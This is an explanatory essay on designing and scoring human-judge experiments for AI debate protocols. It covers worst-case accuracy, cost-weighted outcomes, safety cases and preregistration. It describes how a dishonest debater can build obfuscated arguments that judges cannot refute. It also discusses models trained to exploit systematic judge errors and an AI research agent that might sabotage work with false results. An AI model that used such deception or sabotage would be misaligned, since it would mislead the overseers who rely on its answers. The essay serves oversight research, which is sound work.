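A protocol can do well on the average hard question and still fail badly on some of them. If developers train an AI against the judge, it may learn to exploit those failures. Theoretical work sets a higher standard than a good average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes earlier theory as aiming for provably correct protocols, meaning rules for the debaters and the judge with a mathematical guarantee. Experiments can't provide that guarantee, but they can at least measure how a protocol performs on the questions where it does worst.

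The simplest worst-case measure, accuracy on the worst question, is nearly useless in small samples. Suppose 100 questions all have a true accuracy of 70% and five judges answer each. There is a 96% chance that at least one question will get no more than one right answer, a score of 20% or less. Even with 20 judges per question, the lowest score will usually be 45% or below. Adding more questions would tend to lower it further.

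Researchers can reduce the noise by splitting the judges at random, then using one half to find the worst tenth of the questions and the other half to measure accuracy on them. This is the same precaution as using fresh judgements to measure the effect on hard questions.

The mixed model offers another way, because it estimates from all the data how much questions vary. If the typical hard question has an accuracy of 70% and question effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, a typical judge will do worse than a coin flip on about 20% of hard questions. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the figure is about 5%. Two protocols with the same typical accuracy could therefore differ this much in how often they mislead judges. However, the estimate assumes that question effects follow a bell curve, so it would miss a small group of questions on which the protocol fails completely.

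### Arguments that nobody can refute

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives some reason to expect such a group. It reports that in debates about physics questions, with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of reasoning with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

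Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in code-breaking. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater applies a standard test, which shows that it does. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that no such factor lies below *X* and that none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number.

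Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and they saw no easy way to tell those arguments from honest ones. If an argument has 200 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the flaw 90% of the time, and the argument will then look sound. Distrusting every long argument doesn't help either, since honest arguments about difficult subjects are often long too.

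On ordinary hard questions, a more skilled honest debater can find the flaw and point it out, so the benefit of debate may well grow as questions get harder. With an obfuscated argument, that benefit could suddenly disappear, or debate could do harm if the judge takes the lack of a specific rebuttal as a sign of truth. A trend measured on easy and moderately hard questions therefore may not hold for the hardest ones, and the single "hard" term in the model would average over both kinds of hard question.

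An experiment could treat the hard questions as a separate group. After each debate, the researchers would ask the honest debater whether they knew the opposing answer was wrong and whether they could say where the argument failed. When debaters answer yes to the first and no to the second, accuracy isn't very informative, because the best realistic outcome is a judge who stays near 50%. The judge's stated probability would show whether that happened.

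*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol intended to reduce the problem. One debater still breaks a question into smaller ones, but the protocol doesn't rely on the opponent being able to solve them. The argument for it is mathematical, so whether human judges would do better with it on this kind of question remains to be tested.

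## Which outcome should a study name as primary before it collects data?

Researchers can score the same oversight experiment in many ways, and the scores often support different conclusions. If they pick a score after seeing the results, they can usually find one that favours their protocol. To prevent this, they can name a *primary outcome* in advance, which is the one measure they will use to answer the study's main question. The right choice depends on how people will use the judges' verdicts.

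| Use of the verdict | Suitable primary outcome |
|---|---|
| Someone acts on it directly | Accuracy, or the average cost of errors if some do more harm than others |
| Developers train a model on it | How much more reward true answers earn than false ones |
| It determines whether an expert reviews the case | Average cost of accepted errors and reviews |
| It serves as evidence that a system is safe | Upper limit on the error rate |

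For direct decisions, accuracy works well if all mistakes do equal harm. Suppose instead that approving a faulty program does 5 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does 1. Over 100 verdicts, a protocol with 10 wrong approvals and 20 wrong rejections does 70 units of harm, while one with 18 wrong approvals and 4 wrong rejections does 94. The first protocol is better, despite its lower accuracy (70% versus 78%).

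How judging errors are spread across questions also matters for training. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Two protocols can both have 80% accuracy but differ in this respect. Under one, every question has an 80% chance of a correct verdict, so true answers earn more reward on average for every question. Under the other, judges always get the same fifth of the questions wrong, so training teaches the model to give false answers to those. A study needs several judgements per question to tell the two apart.

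A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Their argument depends on an upper limit on how often the trained agent errs, and on using the agent only where that many errors would be tolerable. Experiments with human judges would help show that people's systematic errors are small. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as maths, where researchers can check the answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check, and that it is hard to know what level of error is low enough.

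Such an argument depends on debate's own error rate, so showing that debate beats consultancy does little to support it. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, that rate was 16%, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 21%. To show with the same confidence that an error rate is below 1%, a study would need about 300 independent judgements with no mistakes.

Repeating a debate lowers the error rate only if the errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues propose debating each of the agent's finished research papers several times and using it only if it passes every time. If errors are independent, a false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would pass five in a row only 0.03% of the time. But if it passes because of a bias that all the judges share, it may pass every time.

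*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers tend to present safety cases after development, to justify deployment, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. Researchers who followed the industries' practice would remeasure the judges' error rate whenever a new model might argue more persuasively.

### Putting a price on errors and reviews

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 10, and that sending a case to an expert who always gets it right costs 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs 10(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than 1 only when *p* is above 90%, so an organisation should accept verdicts above 90% confidence and send the rest for review. Then

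average cost = 10 × share of cases accepted and wrong + 1 × share of cases reviewed

Two judges with the same accuracy can lead to very different losses. Suppose both are right 75% of the time. One always reports 95% confidence, so the organisation accepts every verdict, including the quarter that are wrong, for an average loss of 2.5 per case. The other never reports more than 80% confidence, so the organisation reviews every case, for a loss of 1 per case.

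The cautious judge still adds nothing, because the organisation could review every case without a judge for the same price. A protocol saves money only if its average cost is below 1, which requires the accepted verdicts to be more than 90% accurate.

By this standard, published results look less impressive. In Khan and colleagues' debates, accepting verdicts with at least 75% confidence would give an average loss of 0.74 per case. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, accepting those rated 85 or higher would give a loss of 1.41, more than reviewing everything. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, even verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, so accepting one would give an average loss of 1.2. These conclusions depend on the assumed losses. If the loss from a wrong acceptance were 3 instead of 10, the figure for Carro and colleagues would fall to 0.93.

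Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind an organisation would pass to a person. Showing people the model's two best candidate answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but did not help significantly when it was wrong. If reviewers get 20% of cases wrong, the expected loss per case is 1 for the review plus 0.2 × 10 for errors, or 3. Reviewing everything would then be worse than accepting everything from the overconfident judge.

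The people who will use the verdicts should decide how much weight to give wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and researchers should fix those weights before seeing the data. If nobody can agree on the weights, the Brier score is a reasonable substitute. It is proportional to the avoidable loss averaged evenly over all acceptance thresholds from 0% to 100%.

### How extra outcomes produce false positives

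If a protocol has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing one. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Outcomes calculated from the same verdicts are correlated, which usually lowers this figure but rarely brings it back to 5%.

Two reasonable outcomes can also lead to different conclusions when there may be a real effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students each discussed five questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the right answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

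Jones and colleagues found that students whose adviser had always been right moved their confidence further towards its final answer than those whose adviser had been right half the time (p = 0.026), but were not significantly more likely to adopt that answer (p = 0.086). The team had preregistered both outcomes, putting their hypotheses and analysis plan in a public registry beforehand, and they reported both. Researchers free to choose which outcome to report could have presented the same data as a success or a failure.

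The study ran 22 tests of its eight hypotheses. A strict correction across all 22 would have left only the seven results with p < 0.001 significant. That is harsher than necessary, since two outcomes for one hypothesis largely measure the same thing. Naming one of the two as primary would have been simpler.

Recchia and colleagues preregistered eight hypotheses for their first experiment but only three for their main one, partly to reduce the risk of false positives. They ran the main experiment in two waves. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with AI-written research guidance did significantly worse on all three outcomes (p = 0.027, 0.029 and 0.018). The groups hardly differed among the 39 people in the second wave, and none of the three planned comparisons was significant when the two waves were combined.

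If Recchia and colleagues had stopped after the first wave, they would have had three significant results suggesting that guidance did harm. But all three came from the same answers by the same people, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers between the waves, but a rough calculation from the published averages shows no significant difference between the waves on any of the three outcomes, so there is little evidence that these changes affected the results.

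### What a preregistration should settle

Liu and colleagues set a good example in their detective-story experiment by naming one primary outcome, the suspect each judge accused, and one statistical model to analyse it. They treated their tests of each of the four rhetorical styles as secondary and adjusted them with the *Holm correction*, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The correction raised the p-value of the strongest result, for needlessly long arguments, from 0.052 to 0.209.

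Liu and colleagues also list where they departed from their plan. They halved the bonus for a correct answer to 50 cents, which probably made little difference. The exclusions could matter more. Their preregistration didn't mention reading speed, but a limit of 400 words per minute accounted for nearly all of the 31 people they excluded. Analysing the data with and without those people would show whether the limit affected the result. They also dropped a planned comparison of human and AI judges, although they had collected the data for it.

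Along with the outcome, a study plan should specify which comparison will decide the question. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the before-and-after comparison for debate was significant, but the comparison of final answers between debate and consultancy was not.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can simulate data and run the whole planned analysis on it. If the simulated protocols are equally good, the analysis should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. If they differ by the smallest amount that matters, it should find one at the rate the researchers chose, usually at least 80%. Jones and colleagues used simulation to choose their sample size, as did Recchia and colleagues for their main experiment.

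Simulation also shows which scoring rules are still unwritten, such as how to score a judge who ends at exactly 50%. Recchia and colleagues counted this as wrong in their first experiment and as half right in their second. Either rule is defensible, but choosing between them after seeing the results would give researchers another way to favour a protocol.

Researchers can still explore their data after preregistering a plan, as long as they label the unplanned analyses as exploratory.

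### Repairing a one-sentence plan

Suppose a team writes, "We will compare judge accuracy in debate and consultancy on 100 questions." A reviewer could spot the gaps in this plan before the team collects any data.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Use of the verdicts | Accuracy may be the wrong outcome. |
| Type of consultancy | Deferring to the adviser raises accuracy only if the adviser chooses its own side. |
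| Source and difficulty of the questions | Easy questions leave little room for improvement, and faulty ones blur the result. |
| Number of judgements | With one per question under each protocol, the study would detect a true difference of 84% against 74% only about 40% of the time. |
| Number of questions per judge | Several judgements by one person are not independent. |
| Comparison and statistical test | Before-and-after and between-group comparisons can disagree. |
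| Rules for exclusions, ties and stopping | The team could choose whichever rules favour debate. |
| Feedback to judges | Judges who learn the right answers can also learn whom to trust. |

Feedback alone can change the result. When participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned the right answers, consistently wrong advisers persuaded them 21% of the time and consistently right ones 67%. Without feedback, the wrong advisers persuaded them 48% of the time and the right ones 38%.

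If the verdicts will determine which answers go to an expert, the team could write this instead:

> We will test whether debate is better than open consultancy at helping people decide which AI answers need expert review. We will use 100 questions that a separate group answered with about 50% accuracy and whose answers two experts have checked. We will recruit 400 people and then stop. Each will judge four questions on different topics, two under each protocol in random order, and will learn the right answers only at the end. We will exclude only people who fail a comprehension test before their first question. We will accept verdicts with more than 90% confidence and count the rest as reviewed. Our primary outcome is the average loss per case, counting 10 for each wrong verdict we accept and 1 for each review. We will call debate useful only if its average loss is significantly lower than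 consultancy's and significantly lower than 1, the loss from reviewing everything. We will calculate 95% confidence intervals by resampling judges and questions. Our secondary outcomes, with a Holm correction, are accuracy and the probability judges give to the AI's preferred answer when that answer is wrong. We have run this analysis on simulated data. We will label all other analyses as exploratory.

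The sample size is based on a guess about the results. Suppose judges give half their verdicts with more than 90% confidence under each protocol, and 15% of those are wrong with consultancy and 6% with debate. The average cost is then 1.25 for consultancy and 0.80 for debate. The team would need about 360 independent judgements per protocol for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and about 560 to show that debate's average cost is below 1. The plan provides 800 per protocol, which allows for some similarity between judgements by the same person or on the same question.

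The two main tests need no correction for multiple testing, because debate has to pass both. They would need a correction if passing either one were enough.

Under this plan, debate could fail even if it raised accuracy from 74% to 84%. If judges always reported 95% confidence, the organisation would accept every verdict at an average cost of 1.6, and reviewing every case would cost less.
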